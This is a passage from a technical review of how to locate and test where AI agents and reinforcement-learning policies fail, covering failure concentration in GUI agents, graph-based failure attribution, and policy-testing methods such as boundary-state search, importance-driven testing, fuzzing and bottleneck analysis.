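Most of the failures that the researchers examined by hand involved problems that can occur without a screen connecting two parts of the app, which hints that bottlenecks may not explain them. In the largest category, 28.7% of these failures, the agent was at or near the end of the task and misjudged whether it had finished. A final state with no moves out of it has a betweenness of 0, because no path can pass through it. In another 27.3%, the agent didn't notice that its last action had changed the screen, or wrongly assumed that nothing more was needed there. A further 18.2% involved instructions with several conditions,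 and 11.2% involved particular controls such as filters.

### How much of the concentration comes from visits and chance

Zhang and colleagues used a statistical test to reject the hypothesis that failures are spread evenly over the states, with 20% of the states holding 20% of the failures. But even if every state had the same error rate, states that agents visit more often would collect more failures.

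In the three apps for which the paper gives figures, the most visited quarter of states received an average of 51.57% of all interactions (36.5% in Kitchen Stories, 40.1% in Maps and 78.1% in Booking). If an agent were equally likely to err in every interaction, that quarter would be expected to hold the same share of failures. The most visited fifth would be expected to hold at least four fifths of that share, or about 41%. For these apps, a fair comparison for the 60.4% is therefore closer to 41% than to 20%.

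Ranking states by their number of failures makes failures look more concentrated, even when the agent visits every state equally often. Suppose an agent visits each of ten states ten times and errs on 20% of visits to each state. It makes 20 errors on average, and by chance the two states with the most errors would account for about 7.3 of them, or 37%. If a better agent erred on only 2% of visits, it would make about two errors, and the two worst states would usually contain all of them. So a stronger agent's failures can look more concentrated simply because there are fewer of them.

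Visit counts and chance probably don't fully explain where agents fail. Zhang and colleagues found that success rates neither rose nor fell steadily with the number of visits. They also compared two versions of UI-TARS-7B with the same base model but different later training. Across three apps, the two versions' rankings of states by failure had an average correlation of 0.913. Chance alone would not produce such agreement, although their similar visit counts could account for part of it.

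In the same comparison, the two versions shared only one of their two worst states on Maps. The remaining state was the route map page for one version and the search box for the starting location for the other. As with Dash's gridworld policies, a structural score such as betweenness couldn't have predicted this difference.

### Guidance at the flagged states

To test whether flagging these states was useful, Zhang and colleagues gave the agents advice in them. The system matches the current screen to the three most similar states in the graph. If the agent's past error rate in at least one of them is above 60%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses the record of earlier attempts from those states to suggest an intermediate goal. Advice only in flagged states raised the agents' step-level success rate by 2.8 percentage points on average, while advice at every state lowered it by 3.2 points. In the flagged states,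 the success rate rose from 18.0% to 36.1%.

The two conditions differ in how much advice the agents got as well as where they got it. Advice may do harm where an agent already knows what to do, so part of the benefit could come from giving less advice. Giving the same amount of advice at randomly chosen states, or at the most visited ones, would separate the two effects.

The advice also depends on error rates, whereas the 60.4% depends on failure counts. A screen where the agent failed on both of its visits triggers advice. One where it failed on 30 of 100 visits doesn't, although it accounts for 15 times as many failures.

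In the first experiment, the researchers used overlapping runs to find the flagged states and measure the benefit. They then built the graphs and error rates from two thirds of the runs and tested the advice on the remaining third. The average gain was 1.88 points over 36 agent-task pairs, which covered seven agents. Success improved in 17 pairs, stayed the same in 16 and fell in 3. With three more apps, the average gain was 3.09 points over 57 pairs.

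This is fairly good evidence that an agent's past failures help predict its later ones in the same app. It is less informative for a tester who has a graph but no record of failures, and the researchers tested only apps for which they had earlier runs.

All eight agents are much weaker than the best current models. An extra experiment on the original six tasks used newer but still small models: three sizes of Qwen3-VL, two of UI-Venus-1.5, and GLM-4.6V-Flash. Advice helped in 26 of 36 model-task pairs, with an average gain of 3.29 points. Whether strong current agents would have the same weak screens is an open question.

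### Gates, traps and loops

A graph can also mark structural bottlenecks and failures separately. *TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 7,329 recorded runs by five models (Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-Next). For each task, it combined the steps from all the models' runs into one graph. An edge joins two steps with similar features, such as the tool, the type of command and the file involved, so it doesn't mean that one step followed the other.

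Nian and colleagues then looked for articulation points, nodes whose removal splits a connected part of the graph, such as D in the two-room building. People examined 100 places where a run crossed such a point and found a change of strategy or phase in 82 of them, 4.6 times the rate for randomly chosen consecutive steps. This supports the idea that the right action often changes at a connection between regions. But they used the result to check that the graph made sense, not to predict failures.

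They defined a "trap" as a group of similar steps that occurs mostly in runs with below-average results, after the scores have been smoothed across neighboring groups. Annotators reviewed 50 traps and judged 36% to be exploration rather than mistakes.

Traps seem to matter less when the agent can recover from them. In τ²-bench, where agents use software tools under a set of rules, successful runs were 40 percentage points less likely than failed ones to have entered a trap. In SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in code, successful runs were 11 percentage points more likely than failed ones to have entered a trap and then returned to a productive region. A coding agent can usually undo a bad edit, but a wrong update in τ²-bench may be hard to reverse.

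On SWE-bench, Nian and colleagues also tried two ways to help an agent that reached a step matching a known trap. They either added a short diagnostic note or made the model's choices more random. The better method raised the share of solved tasks from 40.4% to 43.5%. Both methods, like GUITAR's advice, depend on a record of where earlier runs went badly.

Some failures don't occur at a single state. In the logs that Cho and colleagues condensed into graphs, a coding agent's failed runs were 29 steps longer than its successful ones but visited the same number of different states or fewer, which suggests that the agent kept repeating steps. A rule that flagged runs with a very high rate of such cycling was right 95.6% of the time. For tool-using agents on the same τ²-bench tasks, the graphs of successful and failed runs had the same structure and differed only in how often the agents made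 each move. Each node would therefore have the same unweighted betweenness in both graphs.

### Graphs of what each step used

Another group of methods draws a graph of which information each step used. In an example from *DeFA* (2026) with several cooperating agents, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the resulting count is reported at step 19. The graph is 12 → 16 → 19 and leaves out the steps in between because they didn't contribute to the answer. The error was at step 16, where the agent had the right table but drew the wrong conclusion.

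This is called a dependency graph, and it differs from a transition graph in several ways:

| | Transition graph | Dependency graph |
|---|---|---|
| Node | a state that many runs can visit | one output from one run |
| Edge | the agent can move from one state to the other | the later output used the earlier one |
| Loops | possible | impossible, since a step can use only earlier outputs |
| Available | before a new run, if the environment is known | during or after the run |
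| High betweenness | many routes pass through the state | many chains of information pass through the output |

An error in an output that many later steps use can spread widely, so a step's position in a dependency graph is mainly a clue to how much damage an error there would do. A state's position in a transition graph is mainly a clue to how often an agent visits it, and neither position measures how likely an error is.

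#### GraphTracer

Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *GraphTracer*, use a dependency graph to find the step that caused a failure. Their method starts at the wrong final answer and follows the edges backward to every output that contributed to it. It then ranks these candidates by

Impact(v) = α · out-degree(v) + (1 − α) · betweenness(v)

Out-degree is the number of later outputs that used v directly, and betweenness is the number of paths from original sources, such as search results, to the wrong answer that pass through v. α sets the balance between the two. Finally, a counterfactual check corrects the candidate, updates everything that depended on it, and tests whether the run would then succeed.

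Suppose a search at step 2 returns outdated data. Steps 6, 9 and 13 each use it, and step 18 combines their results into a wrong answer. Step 2 has an out-degree of 3 and lies on all three paths to step 18, while each middle step has an out-degree of 1 and lies on one path, so the score correctly ranks step 2 first.

If the search result was correct but the agent misread it at step 9, the graph has the same shape and step 2 still ranks first. Only the counterfactual check can find the cause, because correcting step 9 repairs the answer and there is nothing to correct at step 2. The structural score determines the order in which candidates are checked.

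The main test was Who&When, a collection of failed runs by multi-agent systems, each labeled with the agent and step responsible for the failure. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method identified the right step. AgenTracer, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, analyzes the steps in chronological order.

| Runs | GraphTracer | AgenTracer |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built systems, correct answer provided | 28.63 | 20.7 |
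| Hand-built systems, no answer provided | 27.97 | 20.68 |
| Automatically built systems, correct answer provided | 49.97 | 42.9 |
| Automatically built systems, no answer provided | 44.35 | 38.3 |

GraphTracer was more accurate in every case, but it is unknown how much the impact score contributed. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the dependency graph, the graph-guided training examples or parts of the training reward, but they didn't report a version that kept the graph and ignored out-degree and betweenness.

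Graph structure also partly determines where failures occur in the training data. The researchers created many of the failures by corrupting successful runs, and they chose the original source of each fault with probability proportional to out-degree. They also removed links with high betweenness. Because the researchers put faults in widely used outputs, a model trained on these examples can learn to expect them there. Who&When is therefore a fairer test than this dataset's held-out portion.

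GraphTracer is a trained version of Qwen3-8B. The researchers compared it on their own dataset with models including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken.

### Keeping the graph's size and changing its links

Out-degree may predict faults simply because an early output has more later steps that could use it. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, found that 57% of the labeled faults in 126 Who&When runs were in the first third of the run. These logs don't record which earlier outputs each step used, so Zhao assumed that every step used all of them. Under this assumption, step i in a run of n steps numbered from 0 has an out-degree of n − 1 − i, so within a run, out-degree gives the same information as position.

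A rule based only on a step's position in the run put the labeled step among its top three guesses in 51.6% of runs. Eight features of the run's sequence of actions and handoffs between agents raised this to 61.4%. They also raised the share of correct first guesses from 15.9% to 21.1%, but that gain might be specific to this sample of runs, and a more flexible rule based on position alone did better. GraphTracer's main comparisons don't include a position-only rule.

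Zhao's larger experiment asked whether dependency graphs help predict which runs fail. It used six collections of coding, tool-use and web tasks in which the logs show at least which files, records or pages each step touched. The starting point was a simple model that knew only the numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. Zhao then added four features of the graph:

- the number of edges per step
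- the length of the longest chain
- the largest share of the run that relied directly on one step
- the largest share of the run that one step relied on

The score is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The graph features raised the score by 0.046, 0.085 and 0.142 in three collections but did not raise it in the other three.

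To test whether the specific links mattered, Zhao built fake graphs in which each step used the same number of earlier steps, but different ones. The real graphs scored 0.0003 lower on average than the fake ones, and the difference wasn't reliable in any collection, so which earlier steps were used had no detectable effect. The test could have missed a small effect, because two of the four features are the same in the real and fake graphs by construction. Zhao also predicted only which runs would fail, not where they would fail. Still, the result shows how a graph can appear to predict failure when the prediction comes from simpler properties, such as the number of links.

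### Predicting an error before the agent acts

In *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) predict errors during a run. Each node in their graph is an action that appeared in earlier runs, and each edge joins two actions that followed each other and stores the observation between them. A graph neural network, which combines information from neighboring nodes, classifies the agent's next action before the agent carries it out. The labels include repeating an action, trying something illegal and acting before a precondition is met. If the network predicts an error, the agent gets a warning and can choose again.

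The agents used GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma3-27B, all far behind today's best models. In 10 of 12 combinations of agent and environment, the graph method classified actions more accurately than every alternative. For GPT-4o-mini on the household tasks of AlfWorld, its accuracy was 63.98%, compared with 58.04% for a classifier based on word frequencies. On TravelPlanner, where the same agent plans trips, the word-frequency classifier was slightly more accurate, with 93.35% compared with 92.75%.

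The warnings improved the agents' task success by 14.69% on average. But warnings from the less accurate methods also helped in most cases, perhaps because the agents benefited from thinking again. The researchers varied the direction of the edges and how the network represented each action. Ignoring direction lowered the average accuracy only from 76.09% to 75.70%. They did not test a centrality score.

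*Beyond LLM-Based Reasoning* (Li, Bei and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of the edges more directly. It uses a small network to identify which agent in a failed conversation made which kind of error, with edges connecting consecutive turns and turns by the same agent. The network's average score over two benchmarks was 24.82 with all edges, 22.78 with none, and 22.14 with only the edges between turns by the same agent. On the hardest task in one benchmark, naming both the agent and the type of error, one of the two measures was higher without edges (18.49) than with them (17.42).

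Without the features that describe how unusual each turn is, the average fell further, to 21.04. In this system, the content of a turn helped more than its connections did.

Connections in a graph seem to be most useful when researchers check them. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) gave a language model a graph of causes without checking it further. On long runs by hand-built systems, the model became better at naming the faulty step but worse at naming the responsible agent. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) built a graph of how errors lead to other errors and reran parts of the task to confirm some of the links. This graph improved the identification of error types for most of the models and settings tested. Its nodes are errors that have already happened, so it can help explain a failure but can't show a tester where to look before the first run.

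## Choosing where to test a policy

A tester with no record of earlier failures still has to choose where to start the first trials. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) describe testing in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* as an optimization problem with five parts: the system to test, the set of possible tests, a rule that tells a pass from a failure, the limits on time and money, and a utility function that scores a set of tests. They define a test of a policy as a starting state plus a random seed that fixes everything left to chance. Two testers with the same policy and budget may need different tests because they have different goals.

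### What the tests are for

If the aim is to find as many failures as possible per trial, a bottleneck is a good place to start only when errors there are both likely and serious, and its position in the graph doesn't guarantee either.

Bottlenecks are more useful for covering distinct situations, because they mark the boundaries between regions. A tester can use a doorway this way without expecting the agent to fail there.

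A bottleneck can shorten testing, though a list of bottlenecks isn't enough to guarantee that a policy works. Suppose the policy has no memory, and both the policy and the building are deterministic. Once the agent has reached the goal from D, the tester can stop any later trial when the agent arrives at D, because the rest of the run would be the same. The tester still has to check whether the agent reaches D from each state in the left room.

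### Searching for boundary states

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* starts its safety tests at boundary states, where one wrong action can make failure certain. It finds them with a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before trying another:

1. From the start of the task, try one action after another, going deeper as long as nothing goes wrong.
2. On reaching an unsafe state, or a state with nothing new to try, go back to the last state with an untried action.
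3. Stop at the goal. The path without its abandoned branches is the reference route.
4. Mark the states on this route where the search had to abandon a branch.
5. Replay the route up to a marked state, let the policy take over, and record whether it reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps.

If actions have random effects, the search repeats each action. Seeing an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c takes log(1 − c) / log(1 − p) repetitions, rounded up. For p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, the search needs 22 repetitions of every action in every state.

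The researchers tested agents that had learned to play Super Mario Bros. The agent with the largest set of moves lost a life in about 38% of the tests from boundary states, compared with about 10% for the agent that could only run and jump to the right. Tests that started a few steps before or after a boundary state exposed failures at two places where tests from the exact state had found none. Failures were least common from the boundary states that the agent had explored most, early in the level, which fits the argument that practice lowers the error rate. The main experiments didn't include randomly chosen starting states, so they don't show how much the search improved on chance.

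The search stops once it finds one route to the goal. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) object that a single reference route may not lead to every dangerous situation, and that repeating all actions takes a lot of computation when there are many.

In the seven-state example with a one-way trap off L2, the search can miss the hazard. If it tries L2 first, it enters the trap, backtracks and continues through L3, D and R1 to the goal, so it marks L2. If it goes from L1 to L3 and then straight to D, it reaches the goal without visiting L2, and the tester never learns about the trap. With two-way moves, the search can also turn back only because it has run out of new states, and it may then mark a state where no choice is dangerous.

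The same paper generates many variations of the route for performance tests and favors those that visit new states. These variations reach more of the environment, but the safety tests still use only the reference route.

### Ranking the choices that decide safety

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, avoid the dependence on one route by calculating over all states at once. Their method needs a complete model of the environment, including the probability of each move, and a safety rule, such as never entering the lava. It then works as follows:

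1. For each state, calculate the highest and the lowest probability of staying safe that any policy could have from there.
2. If even the lowest probability meets the required level, mark the state as safe. If even the highest falls short, mark it as failing.
3. Rank the states by how far an action can change the highest achievable probability of safety.
4. Ask the policy what it does in the top-ranked states, and delete its other actions there from the model.
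5. Recalculate, and repeat until the two probabilities nearly agree in every state or the budget runs out.

The ranking in the third step is

rank(s) = maxₐ P(s,a) − minₐ P(s,a)

where P(s,a) is the highest probability of safety that is still achievable after action a. This is the action-value gap with safety as the only reward, except that the choices already observed stay fixed.

In the seven-state example with a trap off D, suppose the rule is never to enter the trap. At first, D has a rank of 1 and all other states have a rank of 0, because from anywhere else the agent can still avoid the trap whatever it does next. If the policy doesn't enter the trap from D, deleting that move makes the trap unreachable, so a single query shows that the policy is safe from every state in the building. If the policy does enter it, D fails, and L3 and R1 then rank highest because moving to D now leads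 to the trap. The set of failing states grows backward from the trap until it contains every state from which this policy ends up there.

A policy that always turned back at D would pass this test, because the rule doesn't require it to reach the goal. Pranger and colleagues note that the ranking can use performance instead of safety.

They tried the method on a 7 × 7 gridworld where slippery tiles surround a patch of lava. The world has 196 states, because the agent can face four directions on each tile. For a policy trained from one fixed start, 33 queries were enough to classify 145 states as safe and the other 51 as failing. When the same procedure picked states at random, it had to query the policy in almost every state. Another policy, trained from random starts, was safe in every state where safety was possible.

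In a drone navigation task with 25,517 states, checking a policy took about 270 seconds with the ranking and 1,793 seconds without it. At the two highest noise levels, the method found 15 and 775 states where the policy was unsafe although a safe choice existed. Random tests also produced hundreds of failures at these levels, but a failed run alone doesn't show whether a better policy could have avoided it.

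The guarantee applies to the model, so it doesn't cover a move that the real environment allows but the model omits. For a skiing game with about 2.2 million states, the researchers grouped similar important states and tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by a factor of up to five but lost the guarantee, because an untested state in a group may still be unsafe.

### Fuzzing and random starts

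Fuzzing, a technique from software testing, needs only a simulator and some way to recognize a failure, though most versions for policies also use the reward. It runs many tests, slightly alters the starting conditions of the promising ones, and runs the altered tests too. MDPFuzz, one of the best-known versions for policies, is more likely to choose starting conditions where a small change has a large effect on the total reward. It keeps an altered test if the agent got less reward than in the original.

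*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You et al., 2026) ran five fuzzing methods and purely random testing for 12 hours each on three tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot crosses rough ground, and in CARLA, a car drives through simulated traffic. A crash counted only if a separately trained policy succeeded from the same start. The table gives the average number of different crashes and, in parentheses, their share of all tests.

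| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |

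MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three tasks. Random testing came second in the two simpler ones, and QDFuzz, which searches for failures that differ in behavior, came second in CARLA. The CARLA counts varied widely over five runs.

A tester who can run only a few trials cares more about the percentage of tests that cause a crash than the total number of crashes. QDFuzz clearly had the highest percentage in BipedalWalker. In MountainCar, MDPFuzz found only 2% more crashes than random testing in total but 44% more per test, because random testing is faster and ran many more tests in 12 hours.

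Two crashes counted as different if either the start or the agent's path differed, so many crashes counted as different could have had the same cause. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's crashes fell into 2 groups of similar behavior, compared with about 6 for random testing and 10 for G-Model. The starting conditions that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods, so each method missed much of what the others found.

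Kang and colleagues also retrained the BipedalWalker agent on each method's crashes and then ran all six methods again. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes led every method to find fewer crashes. SeqDivFuzz had found just 85, but they covered the widest range of starting conditions. After retraining on CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 48% more crashes than before. The experiment used a single task, but it suggests that a few varied failures can be more useful for repairing a policy than thousands of similar ones.

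However, aiming for variety doesn't necessarily reveal more failures. The original MDPFuzz also kept tests that took the agent through unfamiliar sequences of states. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the method and compared it on seven tasks with a simpler version that lacked this rule, which found more failures in most cases. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on neuron coverage, which measures how much of an agent's network the tests activate. In Mountain Car, higher coverage wasn't associated with higher reward.

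### Starting from the hardest tasks

Reward is a poor guide to where to test an agent that nearly always succeeds. In the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, every run that lasts 500 steps earns the same reward, however close the pole came to falling. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) start instead from what makes a task difficult.

The tester first names the hardest value of each adjustable setting, such as a high initial speed for the cart. The method then chooses tests one at a time. For each test, it finds the setting with the widest untested interval, picks a value there, narrows the comparison to earlier tests with similar values, and moves on to the next setting. This spreads the tests evenly but tries extreme values first. If the hardest case is in the middle of the range, a simple transformation gives middle values priority instead.

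The researchers measured how many tests each method needed, on average, to find the first failure. The policies were much stronger than Dash's gridworld policies and failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests.

| Task | Hardest first | Random | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Quality diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 1,617 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 616 | 614 | 567 |
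| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 | 656 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 | 1,789 |

Starting with the hardest settings took 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. On the humanoid robot, though, its advantage over CureFuzz and quality diversity (the approach behind QDFuzz) could be due to chance.

Mountain Car was the exception. The failures were a little to one side of the middle of the valley, although the tester had assumed that the hardest start was at rest in the middle. Rewards around the failures were low, which helped MDPFuzz find one after only 96 tests, not counting the 2,000 successful runs it needed beforehand.

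A list of difficult starts, like a list of bottleneck states, doesn't depend on the policy. Lin and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms on each of the first three tasks. Within a task, agents trained with different algorithms had clusters of failures near the hard settings and scattered failures elsewhere. So someone who has never seen a policy can predict some of its failures. But this prediction used task difficulty, which a connectivity score doesn't measure.

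### The case for bottlenecks

A policy may pass tests that another policy fails. Betten and colleagues used MDPFuzz to collect failures of one strong policy in each of four small Atari-style games and ran 20 other strong policies on a selection of them. On average, these policies failed 24% of the tests in Breakout and 88% in Space Invaders. The researchers then selected tests that many of 15 policies failed and at least one passed, which excluded impossible tests. Selecting tests this way raised the failure rates by roughly 5 to 17 percentage points, but it requires 15 good policies.

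A tester can list bottlenecks without a trained policy, a reward or a definition of danger. *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (2019) notes that many option discovery methods do depend on informative rewards, which ties them to one task, unlike graph methods such as betweenness and minimum cuts. In *Option Discovery in the Absence of Rewards with Manifold Analysis* (2020), the agent scans the environment once without a reward to compute the options, then uses them for whatever rewards come later.

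A tester could likewise list a building's bottleneck states once and reuse the list for new goals and new policies. WEDGE, by contrast, needed a record of a navigation agent's successes and failures to generate houses that targeted the agent's weakness.

Bottlenecks also offer a sensible way to decide which situations are distinct. Testers often divide each state variable into equal intervals and count how many of the resulting cells the tests reach, as *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) does to evaluate CureFuzz. This count doesn't account for walls, and neither do the related measures listed in the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), such as whether tests reach the edges of the state space and what share of state-action pairs they include.

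Suppose a hall of 900 cells connects through one door to a closet of 9. Tests that never enter the closet can still cover 99% of the cells. If a tester picks 20 starting cells at random, there is about an 82% chance that none of them is in the closet. Starting one trial on each side of the door guarantees a start in both regions.

Testing on both sides of the door also exposes any failures in the closet that stay hidden while the agent can't get through. Starting some trials a few steps from the door makes sense too, since some failures in a passage begin with a bad approach.

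A single trial in the hall leaves most of its 900 cells unvisited, so covering both regions doesn't mean testing either one thoroughly. The regions also depend on the detector. According to *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning* (2020), many detectors struggle with bottlenecks that are wider than one state or vary in width, so a detector might not separate the hall from the closet if a double door joined them.

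### Required models and computing costs

The methods differ at least as much in what the tester must already have as in how long they take.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | transition graph | one calculation per environment |
| Search for boundary states | simulator, rule for unsafe states | a few minutes on a laptop for Super Mario Bros. |
| Importance-driven testing | full model with probabilities, safety rule, deterministic policy | about 270 seconds for 25,517 states |
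| Fuzzing | simulator, usually with rewards | 12 hours per method in the comparison by Kang and colleagues |
| Hardest settings first | range and hardest value of each setting | under 3 seconds to the first failure in three simple tasks, 166 seconds for the humanoid |
| Selection by many policies | simulator, candidate tests, several strong policies | 15 runs per candidate test with 15 policies |

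These times come from different computers and tasks, so they show only rough orders of magnitude. Running time can also rise sharply with the complexity of the task. Lin and colleagues found that MDPFuzz's check for unfamiliar behavior took about 553 seconds for a single humanoid test. Preparing 2,000 tests would have taken more than 12 days, so they turned the check off.

Betweenness needs the least information, but it takes a lot of computation on a large graph. The usual exact algorithm takes time roughly proportional to the number of states times the number of edges, which is about 1.5 × 10¹³ operations for 2.2 million states with three moves each. Calculating one set of safety probabilities over 200 time steps on the same graph takes about 1.3 × 10⁹ operations. Importance-driven testing repeats this calculation in every round, but it would still usually be faster. A tester who has a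 full model and a safety rule therefore has little reason to use betweenness to look for safety failures.

### A combined scheme

Bottleneck scores can miss a dangerous choice in a side room, while action-value gaps can concentrate all the tests in one room. A tester who can calculate both could use the bottlenecks to divide the state space and the gaps to choose states within each part:

1. Find the bottlenecks and remove them from the graph. In the seven-state example, removing D leaves the left room and the right room.
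2. For every state, calculate the gap between the values of the best and worst actions, assuming optimal play afterward.
3. Start one trial at each bottleneck and one at the state with the largest gap in each part.
4. Use any remaining trials on the next state in each part's ranking, taking the parts in turn.

The table compares the starting states for three trials in two versions of the building.

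| Layout | By betweenness | By gap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way trap off L2 | D, L3, R1 | L2, R1, D | L2, D, R1 |
| One trap that the agent can enter from L1, L2 or L3 | D, L3, R1 | L3, L1, L2 | L3, D, R1 |

Suppose the policy's only fault in the building with a trap off L2 is that it steps into the trap. Trials from D, L3 and R1, the betweenness list, never visit L2, so they miss the fault. The other two lists include L2.

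When the agent can enter the trap from all three left-room states, the gap is 0.81 at L3 and 0.73 at L1 and L2, compared with 0.19 at R1 and 0.17 at D. The gap list therefore puts every trial in the left room. Suppose the policy avoids the trap but always turns back at D, and would also turn back at R1. In every trial, the agent ends up moving back and forth between L3 and D, so it never reaches R1 and the fault there goes undetected. The combined list includes R1, and a trial there exposes the fault on the first move.

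These examples show only that the scheme can help. It needs a reward and reliable action values, so it loses some of the advantages of using bottlenecks alone. In a building with many doors, it could also use most of a small number of tests on doorways that are easy to get through. No published experiment appears to have tested this combination on trained policies.

One trial per starting state is enough only if nothing is random. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs on 10% of visits to a state, a tester needs 29 trials from that state, or 87 across the three states in the table.

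The tester must also decide what counts as a failure, which is difficult when a mistake only wastes time. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a way to find states where a policy earns less than it could, without calculating the best possible result. They compare two starting states, one easier than the other in the sense that any solution to the harder one also works from the easier one. If the policy does worse from the easier state in every one of several paired runs, it has a fault there. For example, removing the trap off D can only make the building easier. An agent that reaches the goal from D with the trap present but not without it has a fault, even if it never enters a dangerous state.

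Eniser and colleagues also used the states they found as starting points for further training. The number of such states fell clearly in two of six tasks and slightly in another two, and results were mixed in the other two.
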